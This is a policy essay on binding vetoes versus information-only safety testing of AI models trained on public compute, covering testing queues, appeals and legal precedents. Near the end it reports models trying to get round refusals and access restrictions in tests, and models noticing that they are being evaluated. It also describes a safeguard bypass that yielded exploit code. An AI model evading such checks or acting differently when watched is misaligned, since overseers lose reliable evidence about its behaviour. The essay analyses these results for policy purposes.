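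Call the number of models that arrive per day *a* (here 1/12), and the number the team can finish per day *s* (here 1/10). Then

average time to a result = 1 / (*s* − *a*) = 60 days,

and the share of models that take longer than *t* days is

e^(−(*s* − *a*)*t*).

About 61 per cent of models (e^(−0.5)) would miss a 30-day window, even though the testing team is idle for a sixth of the time.

When testers have no models to test for a fortnight, they can't save that time for a week when three arrive. The less slack they have, the longer they take to clear each backlog.

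Small gains in testing speed therefore greatly reduce delays. If the average test takes 8 days instead of 10, the average time to a result falls from 60 days to 24, and the share of models that miss a 30-day window falls from 61 to 29 per cent. The table applies both speeds to the window lengths in the American proposals.

| Window | Where the figure comes from | Late if tests average 10 days | Late if tests average 8 days |
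|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Some in industry, on the executive order | 79% | 56% |
| 21 days | Warner's July bill (minimum) | 70% | 42% |
| 30 days | Signed executive order (maximum) | 61% | 29% |
| 45 days | Warner's September bill (minimum) | 47% | 15% |
| 90 days | Rejected May draft (maximum) | 22% | 2% |

Shortening each test by two days reduces lateness nearly as much as tripling the window from 30 days to 90. Adding a second team reduces it more than either. With two teams and 10-day tests, developers get a result in 12 days on average, and only about 8 per cent of models miss a 30-day window. A single team that worked only for the public cluster would do about as well if it received six models a year. A compute programme risks having its models share a queue with those of the big commercial labs, which the institute will understandably test first.

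If every test in the example took exactly 10 days, the average time to a result would be 35 days instead of 60, so making test times more predictable would help even if the average test were no faster. But rival companies often launch models within days of each other, which makes a backlog worse than random arrivals would.

A second team may also be hard to hire. Khan reads the draft Great American AI Act, from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, as implying about $100 million a year for CAISI. She expects the chips for running tests to be a fairly small part of the cost. The hard part will be paying for experts whom AI companies also want, and building computer systems that can handle classified material.

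On a public cluster, the institute can easily save time by testing copies of the model that Larkfield stores during training. Copies from the last weeks of a run have roughly the abilities of the finished model, so the testers could prepare most of their work on dangerous capabilities before the window opened. They would still need the finished product to test its filter and its refusals.

### What each default does with the late models

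Take 100 models in the slower version of the queue, with 10-day tests and a 30-day window. About 61 will be late.

If the default allows release, the result depends on what the team does with a model whose window has closed. If it finishes every test anyway, the reports on those 61 models arrive after their developers could have released them, and some developers may already have published the weights. If the team instead drops each model on day 30, it would finish about 80 of the 100 tests on time, because it would no longer spend days on models that might already be public. Nobody would finish the other 20 or so, which would tend to be the longest tests. A test often takes longer because the testers have found something worrying and want to look further, so the team would be dropping some of the models that most needed its attention.

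If the hold continues, no model goes out untested, but 61 models are late. In this kind of queue, a model that has already waited 30 days waits another 60 on average, so the late models take an average of 90 days in all. With 8-day tests, only 29 models are late, and they wait an average of 24 days past the end of the window. The time a developer loses to a continuing hold therefore depends mostly on how well the government staffs its institute.

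A single 30-day extension, one version of Khan's proposal, would still leave 37 of the 100 models unfinished if tests average 10 days, but only 8 models if they average 8 days. An extension works well for an institute that is occasionally late, but not for one that is always overloaded, which would need Khan's other suggestion, proper funding.

The institute can also choose which models to test first instead of testing them in order of arrival. If models can be released when time runs out, it should start with those that look most dangerous or that can't be withdrawn. A biology model whose developer plans to publish the weights would be tested before a customer service chatbot. If models are held until testing is finished, the same policy is harder on the chatbot's developer, who may wait for weeks while riskier models are tested.

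Each default also gives one side a reason to waste time. Where release is automatic, Larkfield might submit its model on Christmas Eve, or send the testers a faulty connection and take a week to repair it. The testing window should therefore open only once the testers have everything on the agreed list, and the clock should stop while Larkfield fixes a fault. But the institute could then gain time by asking for another document whenever it fell behind. A fair rule would give the institute a few days after submission to say what is missing, and after that the clock would stop only for faults on Larkfield's side.

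### What deadlines did to drug review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has worked under deadlines for decades, and researchers have studied what happened to the drugs afterwards. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies pay fees that fund extra reviewers. In return, the agency accepted target times for its decisions, originally 12 months for an ordinary application and six for an urgent one. If the FDA misses a target, the drug stays off the market until the agency decides. But the fees lapse unless Congress renews them every five years, which gives the agency a strong reason to meet its targets.

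In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that FDA approvals of new drugs bunched up just before review deadlines once the law setting those deadlines took effect. They also compared drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. The drugs approved just before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons, 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a "black box" warning (the FDA's most serious kind), and 3.3 times the odds of having at least one form discontinued by the manufacturer.

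The first of these figures is very imprecise because withdrawals are rare. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.3 to 27.8, so the increase could be slight or enormous.

The obvious explanation is that reviewers hurried. Another is that difficult drugs take longer to review, so decisions on them are more likely to fall near the deadline, in which case the deadline did no harm. The comparison group somewhat weakens this second explanation because it included drugs that the FDA approved after their deadlines, and the most difficult cases should have been among those.

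Nardinelli, Lanthier and Temple (2008), all FDA staff, disputed the result in the same journal that July. They objected to errors in how the study had dated and classified drugs, and found no reliable link in their own analysis. Carpenter and his co-authors corrected their data and maintained that the pattern remained. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) again found that approvals piled up before deadlines and that the drugs approved then had more safety problems. Records from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that the deadlines had reduced discussion late in the review.

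The evidence for bunching seems solid, and the extra safety problems are likely but uncertain in size. Even if those problems are real, the deadlines may still have done more good than harm. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster access to drugs under the 1992 law had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons had led to the loss of no more than about 56,000 years of life.

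The FDA's experience suggests that a continuing hold does not remove the pressure to decide quickly. Its reviewers could legally have taken longer, but they still rushed their decisions. An AI safety institute whose minister complains about every late result might likewise pass a model on day 30 that it would have questioned on day 35. Under information-only testing, the rush would more likely produce a thin report. A programme could check for rushed approvals by recording the day of every result and seeing whether models cleared in the last few days of the window had more problems later, although with six models a year it would take a long time to learn much.

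### Permission by silence

American drug law has the opposite default at an earlier stage. A company that wants to start testing a new drug in people sends the FDA its laboratory results and its plan for the trial. Under the agency's rules for investigational drugs, the trial may begin 30 days later unless the FDA orders a "clinical hold", much as a merger can go ahead when its waiting period runs out.

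This is release by default, but with two features that OpenAI's version lacks. The FDA can order a hold if the company hasn't supplied enough information to judge the risk, so the company can't benefit from a poor submission. The FDA can also stop a trial that has already begun, even if it missed the 30-day deadline.

Automatic permission is tolerable for an early drug trial because it involves only a few dozen consenting volunteers whom doctors are watching. If something goes wrong, the harm is limited and the trial can end that day. The closest thing in AI is a service that a developer opens to a few hundred known customers and monitors closely. Publishing a model's weights is more like selling a drug in every pharmacy with no way to recall it, and a drug can't be sold until the FDA approves it, even if the review runs late.

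The default in a compute agreement could follow the same division. If the testing window closed with the tests unfinished and no serious finding so far, Larkfield could offer the model as a limited, monitored service while the institute kept testing. It couldn't publish the weights until the institute had finished.

This would still leave Larkfield waiting if the institute never finished. The agreement could allow one 30-day extension, with written reasons, after which a senior official outside the institute would have to choose between releasing the weights and finding more testers. It could also require the programme to compensate Larkfield for delays, for example with free computing time to run its service for every day the hold lasted beyond the window. A shortage of testers would then also burden the government, giving the people who set the institute's budget a reason to fix it.

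## How can a developer challenge a stop order?

Suppose the authority forbids Larkfield to release its model, and Larkfield thinks the toxin finding is wrong. A start-up with a few months of cash needs an answer within weeks, from people who can tell whether the model is dangerous. Courts usually take longer and prefer to leave technical questions to experts. Larkfield would therefore do best to try the routes below in order. The times for the technical review and the panel are suggestions, because the compute agreement would have to create both. The court times are rough estimates.

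| Route | Who hears it | What Larkfield must show | Time to a decision | Release in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second technical review | Institute staff who didn't run the first tests | The finding is wrong, or a fix works | About 10 days | No |
| Independent panel | Outside experts and a lawyer | The danger doesn't meet the agreement's standard | About 28 days | Only as a limited service, if the panel agrees |
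| Contract claim | A civil court, or in the US usually the Court of Federal Claims | The authority broke the agreement | Often more than a year | No, unless a court orders it, which the Court of Federal Claims rarely can |
| Judicial review | A court that can overturn official decisions | The authority acted unlawfully, unreasonably or unfairly | Weeks for an interim order, months or more for a judgment | Only if the court suspends the stop order |

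### A second technical review

Larkfield might argue that the model's instructions fail in a laboratory, or that anyone can get the same help from a model already on the market. It might also accept the finding but say that a new filter solves the problem. The institute can check each of these claims by running more tests. The original tests took 20 days, but the review would cover only one finding, so 10 days seems reasonable.

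American drug regulation has a similar step. When a company answers the concerns behind a clinical hold, the FDA has 30 days to respond, and the trial stays on hold until it does.

The reviewers should be people who didn't work on the first tests, because most testers don't like finding that they delayed a product by mistake. But colleagues often share the same methods. If the whole institute wrongly believes that a certain quiz predicts laboratory skill, the second team will probably repeat the first team's false alarm.

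### An independent panel

British construction law lets either party to a building contract take disputes, including technical ones, to an independent adjudicator, who normally has 28 days to decide. Both sides must follow the decision unless a court or arbitrator later reaches a different one.

A compute agreement could copy this. The two sides would name three people in advance to hear appeals, perhaps a toxicologist, an engineer who tests models and a retired judge. If a board made the original decision, its members couldn't hear the appeal.

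The panel should judge the danger itself, not just whether the authority's view was reasonable, because it would hear few cases and its members would know the subject. But it should apply the authority's standard of risk. If Larkfield could win by showing that a catastrophe was unlikely, the appeal would undo a veto meant to stop small chances of enormous harm.

While Larkfield waits, it shouldn't be able to publish the weights, but the panel could let it offer a service to a few hundred known customers, with toxin questions blocked. The panel could rule on such a service within a few days. Under a US Interior Department rule in the Code of Federal Regulations' *General provisions*, the department's appeals boards had 45 days to decide whether to suspend a decision during an appeal, which would be far too slow here.

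### Contract claims and judicial review

In the United States, the legal basis of a stop order affects which court can hear the case. Nobody can sue the federal government without its consent, which Congress has given in separate statutes. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) lets federal district courts set aside an agency's unlawful decisions. The Tucker Act sends most contract claims against the government to the Court of Federal Claims, which mainly awards money.

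If Congress gave an agency the veto, Larkfield could ask a judge to cancel the stop order. Stan reported that the Senate negotiators' draft included a right to go to federal court. If the veto exists only in a compute agreement with a federal agency, the government will say that Larkfield has a contract claim. A year or two later, Larkfield might win damages for the delay, but not permission to release the model. To win damages, it would have to prove what an unreleased product from a company with no sales would have earned.

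The boundary between the two kinds of case is unclear. In *Megapulse v. Lewis* (1982), a company that had worked for the Coast Guard wanted to keep its technical data from competitors. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, let the company sue in district court because its claim rested on its property rights. In interim orders in 2025, the Supreme Court indicated that challenges to cancelled research grants belong in the Court of Federal Claims, but it let a challenge to the policy behind some of the cancellations stay in district court. Larkfield might therefore need one lawsuit over its own model and another over the institute's general rules.

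Larkfield's options also depend on who holds the weights. If Larkfield has them, it could release the model, wait for the government to sue, and then argue that the stop order was invalid. This would be risky, since if it lost it could have to repay the compute and pay a large penalty. If the weights are on the public cluster, Larkfield has to persuade a court to order their return. It would probably argue that the case is about its property, as Megapulse did.

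Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon gives an idea of how quickly American courts can move. The Defense Department labelled the company a supply chain risk after it refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The department relied on two statutes, and challenges under one of them go straight to the D.C. Circuit (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic therefore filed challenges in two courts on 9 March.

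A federal judge in California blocked the government's measures against Anthropic after 17 days and ruled for the company on most of its claims in August (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The D.C. Circuit refused after 30 days to pause the other supply-chain-risk label, although it expected Anthropic to suffer some irreparable harm (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026). It ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

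The Washington judges decided whether to pause the label by weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as quoted by longform.social, against interference in how the military gets AI during a conflict. A start-up that wants to sell a model linked to a toxin would probably lose a similar comparison.

The California judge could reject the government's case without deciding any hard question about AI. The government's main fear, according to its four-page memo, was that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation, but the undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic can't reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it. A court would find it harder to decide whether a novice could follow Larkfield's toxin instructions. It would probably defer to testers who had considered the evidence and explained their conclusion.

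In Britain, a developer would challenge a statutory order in the Administrative Court, promptly and normally within three months. A claim under Bristol's terms would go to the ordinary civil courts, which can award damages and order someone to hand over property. The two kinds of claim overlap more than in the United States. In *Braganza v BP Shipping* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that an employer must exercise a contractual discretion rationally and in good faith, and English courts have applied similar limits to other contracts.

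In the EU, a developer has two months to challenge a Commission order in the General Court. The order stays in force unless the court suspends it to prevent serious and irreparable harm. Financial loss rarely counts as irreparable unless it threatens the company's survival, which a start-up may be able to show. Most disputes under the EU's standard research grant agreements also go to the General Court, so a contract claim under an EU compute agreement could go to the same court as a challenge to a statutory order.

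### The June 2026 directive

The export control order that Anthropic received on 12 June shows what happens when a government can stop a model but has no agreed procedure for testing and appeal. The case didn't involve public compute.

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days earlier. Both use the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company, the US government, Britain's AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before its launch.

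The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm, and Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. The letter, from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, barred the company from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no reason, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

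Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confidentially notify a single company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. These letters usually concern sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to particular customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes the breadth of this one as unprecedented.

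The legal basis for Lutnick's order was weak in places. He cited a rule about military intelligence users from a short list of countries, including Russia and China, but the order covered foreign nationals from everywhere. He also cited a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives reasons to doubt that letting someone use a model counts as an export: the user never sees the weights, and BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the authority plausible on its face. But he notes that in January the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which would hardly have been necessary if existing law were clear.

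The two sides also disagreed about the facts. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the technique could make a cyber weapon work, and that the government acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. If he is right, Anthropic had some informal warning. Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that all eight other models the company tried, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

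A second technical review could probably have checked that claim within days by giving the other models the same task. The order was in force for 18 days. In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the rules didn't require one (S&P Global, 2026). He said the department had evaluated the risk, and pointed to CAISI as the body that does such assessments.

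Anthropic had several formal routes, but none looked promising. It could apply for a licence, and the State, Defense and Energy departments would normally review the application. It could also appeal within 45 days to Kessler, the Under Secretary who runs BIS, but he would have been reviewing a letter signed by his own boss. BIS's *Appeals and Judicial Review* requires him to give written reasons "within a reasonable time", and the order stays in force unless he suspends it.

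Suing over the order would have been harder for Anthropic than suing the Pentagon. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024) exempts most export control decisions from review under the Administrative Procedure Act, so Anthropic would mainly have had to argue that the department had exceeded its statutory powers or violated the Constitution. One of Anthropic's customers, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June. It asked a judge to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The government lifted the controls a week later.

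Anthropic negotiated instead. It trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong. The last controls ended on 30 June, and both models were available again the next day.

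Alongside that news, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to help its testers and a lot of computing power. It presented these commitments as part of a long collaboration, and they may well be good policy. But a developer with no usable appeal has to bargain, and officials can then ask for things that have little to do with the danger. Larkfield would have much less to offer in that bargaining than Anthropic did.

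The government could call on capable testers, but it had no published rule for how serious a bypass had to be to justify a stop order. Anthropic is now drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would rate a bypass by how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. A compute agreement needs a similar scale for each danger it covers, because without one a panel can't decide whether a stop order was justified.

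### Secret evidence

Larkfield can't answer evidence it hasn't seen, and some evidence about a toxin or a cyberattack may be classified. The leading American case is *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014). Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought four wind farm projects in Oregon near airspace that the US Navy used for training. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) ordered it to stop construction, and President Obama then ordered it to sell the projects. Officials never showed Ralls the evidence behind either order.

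The D.C. Circuit held that the government had taken Ralls's property without a fair procedure. The government should have told the company what it planned to do, shown it the unclassified evidence and given it a chance to respond. Ralls had no right to see the classified evidence. By law, no court could review the president's decision itself, but the judges could still review how he had reached it. Ralls settled with the government in 2015.

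The same court applied this rule in August to Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors that the Pentagon had put on a public list of "Chinese military companies". The D.C. Circuit (2026) held that the label affected Hesai's reputation and legal position, so the company should have seen the unclassified material before it was listed. But the court left the label in place while the Pentagon reconsidered, so Larkfield could win a similar case and still be unable to release its model.

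Larkfield's claim would also be weaker than Ralls's, because the company agreed to the veto when it took the compute. The agreement should therefore give Larkfield the right to see the evidence and reply before the authority decides. American courts excuse officials from giving notice in a real emergency, but an emergency is unlikely here because Larkfield can't release the model until the testing window closes.

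Classified evidence needs its own procedure. In American export control cases, the government can show it to the judge alone. Britain uses special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who see the evidence and argue for the excluded party. They generally can't discuss the evidence with that party. A compute programme could choose panel members with security clearance and let Larkfield name a cleared expert to question the testers.

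### Limits on conditions attached to public money

Larkfield might also argue that the government had no right to impose the condition. *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013) concerned a law that funded work against HIV/AIDS abroad but required recipients to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. The US Supreme Court struck down the requirement by six votes to two, holding that Congress can decide what its money pays for but can't use the money to control what recipients say outside the programme.

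A veto over a model trained on public chips would probably survive this test because the programme paid for that model, but a veto over every model Larkfield releases, including those it trains on rented chips, would be much more likely to fail. The rule protects speech, though, and American courts haven't settled whether publishing weights is speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. That reasoning fits weights poorly, since people can't read them.

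The case also matters for information-only testing. A clause requiring Larkfield to report what the testers found seems fairly safe, but one requiring it to declare that it agrees with them would look a lot like the prostitution policy.

Officials also can't use their powers to punish criticism. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic for airing their dispute in public. The D.C. Circuit's later ruling for the Pentagon under the other statute leaves some doubt about how much protection companies have. A compute agreement could remove that doubt by stating that Larkfield may criticise the testers publicly without risking its allocation.

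### Appeals under information-only testing

If Larkfield alone decides on release, it has no stop order to appeal. But it may still want to challenge a finding it considers a false alarm, because one sentence about toxins in a public report could frighten off customers and investors.

American courts would rarely help a developer. In *Flue-Cured Tobacco Cooperative v. EPA* (2002), tobacco companies and growers challenged a federal report that classed second-hand smoke as a cause of cancer. The appeals court dismissed the case because the report had no direct legal effect, even if it led others to restrict smoking. The Information Quality Act lets people ask federal agencies to correct what they publish, but the same court held in 2006 that the Act gives nobody a legally enforceable right to accurate information.

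A damaged reputation isn't usually enough for a due process claim either. The Pentagon put the Chinese drone maker DJI on the same list as Hesai, and according to the Yale Journal on Regulation, DJI lost its due process claim partly because it remained a market leader after the listing. Larkfield would have a stronger claim if federal agencies refused to buy models with serious unresolved findings, because the report would then deprive it of the right to compete for government contracts.

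The agreement should therefore provide its own way to dispute a finding. The institute could send Larkfield a draft 10 days before the report becomes final, and a second team could recheck anything Larkfield contests. If Larkfield and the institute still disagreed, the report would include both views. Larkfield should also be able to attach its reply to any confidential copy sent to another department, since officials may act on a report that the public never sees. If the institute wanted to publish a trade secret, Larkfield might be able to go to court, as Megapulse did.

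Larkfield could abuse this process by disputing a correct finding for months while selling the model to customers who didn't know about the danger. To prevent this, the agreement could let Larkfield delay publication of the finding only while it also delays the model's release. If Larkfield released the model, the institute's finding would go on the public register that day, marked as disputed.

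## Which design stops more harmful releases among the models tested?

If the tests are equally good under both designs, a binding veto stops more dangerous models than information-only testing, because some developers will release a model despite a correct warning. It also stops more safe models. To compare these errors, we assume for now that every developer accepts the compute under either design and that all results arrive on time.

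### One hundred models

Suppose a programme tests 100 models, 5 of which are dangerous. The test catches 80 per cent of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the 95 safe ones. On average it flags 13.5 models, 4 of them dangerous and 9.5 safe. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody seems to have measured the real ones.

The authority stops every flagged model under the veto. Under information-only testing, developers act on half the flags and are no better than chance at telling which flags are correct.

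| | Veto on every flag | Information-only testing |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models stopped | 4 | 2 |
| Safe models stopped | 9.5 | 4.75 |
| Dangerous models released | 1 | 3 |

Developers might do better than chance at choosing which warnings to heed, because they know their own models. If they heeded three of the four correct warnings and only two of the false alarms, a veto would stop one more dangerous model and 7.5 more safe ones than information-only testing would. But they might also do worse than chance, because a developer has the most to gain from ignoring a warning about its most capable model, which may also be its most dangerous.

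### When is a flagged model worth stopping?

As before, call the harm from releasing a dangerous model *H* and the loss from stopping a safe one *C*. Stopping all the flagged models prevents 4*H* of harm and costs 9.5*C*. It is worth doing when

4*H* > 9.5*C*, or *H* > 2.4*C* (approximately).

Now suppose the developer bears the whole loss from stopping a safe model but only a tenth of the harm from a dangerous one. It will stop a flagged model only when

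0.4*H* > 9.5*C*, or *H* > 24*C* (approximately).

The two designs lead to different decisions only when the harm is between 2.4 and 24 times the loss. Below that range, a sensible authority would let flagged models through, so the veto would change nothing. Above it, a developer that trusted the test would stop without an order. If the harm is ten times the loss, for example, stopping the flagged models prevents 40*C* of harm to society at a loss of 9.5*C*. The developer counts only 4*C* of that harm, so it releases the models.

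Both thresholds depend heavily on how common dangerous models are. If only 1 model in 100 were dangerous, which may be closer to the truth for university projects, the thresholds would rise to about 12 and 124. The developer's threshold also depends on who benefits from a safe model. If customers would get half the benefit, the developer loses only half as much by stopping the model, and its threshold falls from 24 to 12.

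A veto can still be necessary for catastrophes, even though their harm is far more than 24 times the loss, because Larkfield can't lose more than the £10 million it is worth. When it decides what to do about a flag, it weighs 4 × £10 million against 9.5 times its loss from stopping a safe model. If that loss is more than about £4.2 million, Larkfield does better by releasing, however many people the toxin could kill. Shelving its only product could easily cost a start-up that much.

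For the largest harms, stopping only the flagged models isn't enough either. Of the 86.5 models that pass the test, one is dangerous. If *H* is more than 85.5 times *C*, an authority following the same rule should hold every model, including those that passed. At the ratio of 1,000 used earlier for a catastrophe, the test would have to catch at least 98.3 per cent of dangerous models before a pass could justify release.

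### How a veto changes the developer's research

The example takes the 100 models as given. In practice, a developer decides how much safety work to do and when to abandon a project partly by guessing what the authority will accept. Henry and Ottaviani's *Research and the Approval Process* (2019) presents a mathematical model of this problem with drug regulation in mind.

In this model, a company pays for research into a product that may be good or bad, and it earns the same amount from approval either way. An evaluator gains from approving a good product and loses from approving a bad one, but pays nothing for the research. As results arrive, both sides update a shared estimate of the probability that the product is good. The company stops the research if the estimate falls too low, and the evaluator approves the product once the estimate is high enough.

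How confident the evaluator must be before it approves a product depends on its powers. Suppose it loses 24 times as much from approving a bad product as it gains from approving a good one. It then breaks even when it is 96 per cent sure that the product is good. If the company can apply only once and the evaluator must answer yes or no, the company does just enough research to reach 96 per cent and then applies.

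If the evaluator can instead require the company to do more research, it will always do so at 96 per cent. Approval at that point gains the evaluator nothing on average, so it loses nothing by waiting, and the company pays for the extra work. But the company can foresee that approval will take longer and cost more, so it gives up sooner when early results are disappointing and abandons some good products.

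An evaluator that can commit in advance chooses a standard between these two. It accepts slightly weaker evidence to keep the company researching. Both sides do at least as well as when the evaluator can keep asking for more evidence.

Giving the evaluator more power therefore prevents more bad approvals but loses more good products. If research were free and delay harmless, an evaluator that committed to a standard would make neither error. Once research is expensive enough or delay harmful enough, the company and the evaluator are better off in total if the company gets its single yes-or-no application.

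That result supports information-only testing less than it first appears to, because the evaluator can still say no. Henry and Ottaviani compare the single application to the early twentieth-century system in which a council of the American Medical Association screened drugs, and doctors and patients then decided whether to use them. Information-only testing with published reports puts a developer's customers in a similar position. But a bad drug harmed the patients who chose it, whereas most of the people a toxin would kill would not be Larkfield's customers. The basic model also leaves out liability and assumes that the company can't hide its results.

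The model does suggest that the authority holding a veto on public compute should publish its standard before training starts and should not keep asking for one more test. The programme can also reduce the research costs that count against a veto, because the institute pays for its own tests and Larkfield can run its safety experiments on free chips, but Larkfield would still lose out from any delay.

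In an extension of the model, the evaluator also counts the company's costs, and its best choice is sometimes to block research on an unpromising product from the start. A compute programme can easily do the same by rejecting a proposal for an AI model that it would almost certainly refuse to clear.

### Candour

Developers may tell testers less if the testers' findings can block a launch. In the example, developers heed half of the flags raised by information-only testing, and the veto stops more dangerous models unless reduced candour cuts the share that its test catches from 80 to 40 per cent or lower. If developers heeded nine flags in ten, information-only testing would stop 3.6 dangerous models, and the veto would stop fewer than that once its catch rate fell below 72 per cent. The loss of candour is therefore most worrying where developers already take warnings seriously.

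Drug companies have had reasons to hide bad results from a regulator with a veto. Henry and Ottaviani's 2014 draft of *Research and the Approval Process* cites the allegation that Merck withheld evidence about the side effects of its painkiller Vioxx for several years. Merck paid more than $4.8 billion to settle complaints.

The draft, which uses somewhat different assumptions from the published paper, lets the company misreport its results. If the product turns out to be bad, the company expects a penalty that grows with the size of the lie. The company always exaggerates, but the regulator can infer the true results because it knows when such a company would stop researching. The regulator even does better with a moderate penalty than with one severe enough to prevent lying, because the prospect of being penalized for a lie discourages the company from persisting with poor products.

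A safety institute shouldn't rely on this result. It wouldn't know when or why Larkfield's engineers stopped looking for toxin problems, so it couldn't infer the truth from an optimistic report. Since a start-up probably couldn't pay a large penalty after a disaster, the compute agreement should penalise concealment whenever the institute discovers it, even if the model has harmed nobody.

### Tuning to the test

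A developer can also pass by improving its score without making its model safer. Suppose the authority stops any model that gives useful answers to 20 or more of 200 questions about toxins. Larkfield could train its model on similar questions until it gave useful answers to only 19. Someone who phrased a request differently might still get the dangerous information.

Larkfield would want a good score under either design, but one more bad answer could block its launch under the veto, while it would barely change the report under information-only testing. The incentive to tune is therefore stronger with a veto, especially one with a fixed pass mark.

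Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, describe a similar problem with laws that apply above a set amount of training compute. Developers may keep their models just below the line, and regulators may respond with audits that burden everyone without making the models safer. They add that OpenAI's small o1-mini model, released in 2024, could outperform many frontier models at coding although it almost certainly fell below the threshold in a California bill from that year. A public cluster can count its own chip hours, so disputes about training compute should be rarer there, but this doesn't help with a pass mark on a toxin test.

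The best defence against a developer tuning its model to a test is to use questions the developer hasn't seen. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two tests that the company built after training the model. In one, a second AI system has just refused to let the model carry out an action. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, tried to get round the refusal in 5 per cent of runs, and Astra never did. In the other, the model encounters a warning such as an access restriction. Astra tried to get round it in 19 per cent of runs, compared with 64 per cent for Sol. OpenAI couldn't have tuned Astra to either test, although it could have trained it on similar situations.

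A safety institute could likewise write some of its questions after Larkfield submits the model. It would need to replace them regularly, since each report gives the developer clues about what the testers ask.

Fresh questions don't help if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves better as a result. Apollo Research, a private testing organisation, found that Astra's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41 per cent of samples at one high setting, compared with 28 per cent for the older GPT-5.5. At Astra's maximum setting, the figure was 51 per cent. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. An authority with a veto would have no good reason to block a release if it treated such a result as proof of safety.

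### What testers can see

Testers are more likely to both underestimate and overestimate a model's dangers when developers restrict their access, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They may miss what a model can do if they have little access, and they may overestimate a danger if they lack the time or context to repeat a test or find out why it gave an odd result.

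The paper distinguishes three levels of access to the model. Black-box testers can only send it questions and read what it writes, sometimes including its reasoning. Grey-box testers can also see some of its internal workings, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words. White-box testers can examine all its internal workings and fine-tune it. Fine-tuning is particularly useful for Larkfield's model because it can show whether the model lacks dangerous knowledge or has only learned to refuse.

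Charnock and colleagues suggest giving testers white-box access and comprehensive information when a release decision depends on the results, as it does under a binding veto. They think black-box access may be enough for a minor update or a low-risk model.

Testers often get much less than this. Apollo and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra, but could run large numbers of tests and read the model's reasoning on only two of those days.

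Suppose better access raised the catch rate in the example from 80 to 95 per cent and halved the false alarm rate to 5 per cent. A veto would then stop 4.75 dangerous models and 4.75 safe ones. Stopping a flagged model would be worthwhile once the harm exceeded the loss, and a developer that bore a tenth of the harm would stop once the harm exceeded ten times the loss, rather than 24 times. Half the flags would be correct, up from 30 per cent, so developers would have less excuse to dismiss a warning as a false alarm. Better access therefore helps under both designs, and under information-only testing it may persuade some developers to stop flagged models voluntarily.

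Letting testers examine a model's filters also carries risks, because they learn how to defeat them and a leak could help attackers or competitors. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* argues that such concerns shouldn't prevent safety-critical testing. It recommends giving testers only the access they need, for a limited time. Testing on the public cluster would reduce the risk of a leak, because the model's weights could stay there.

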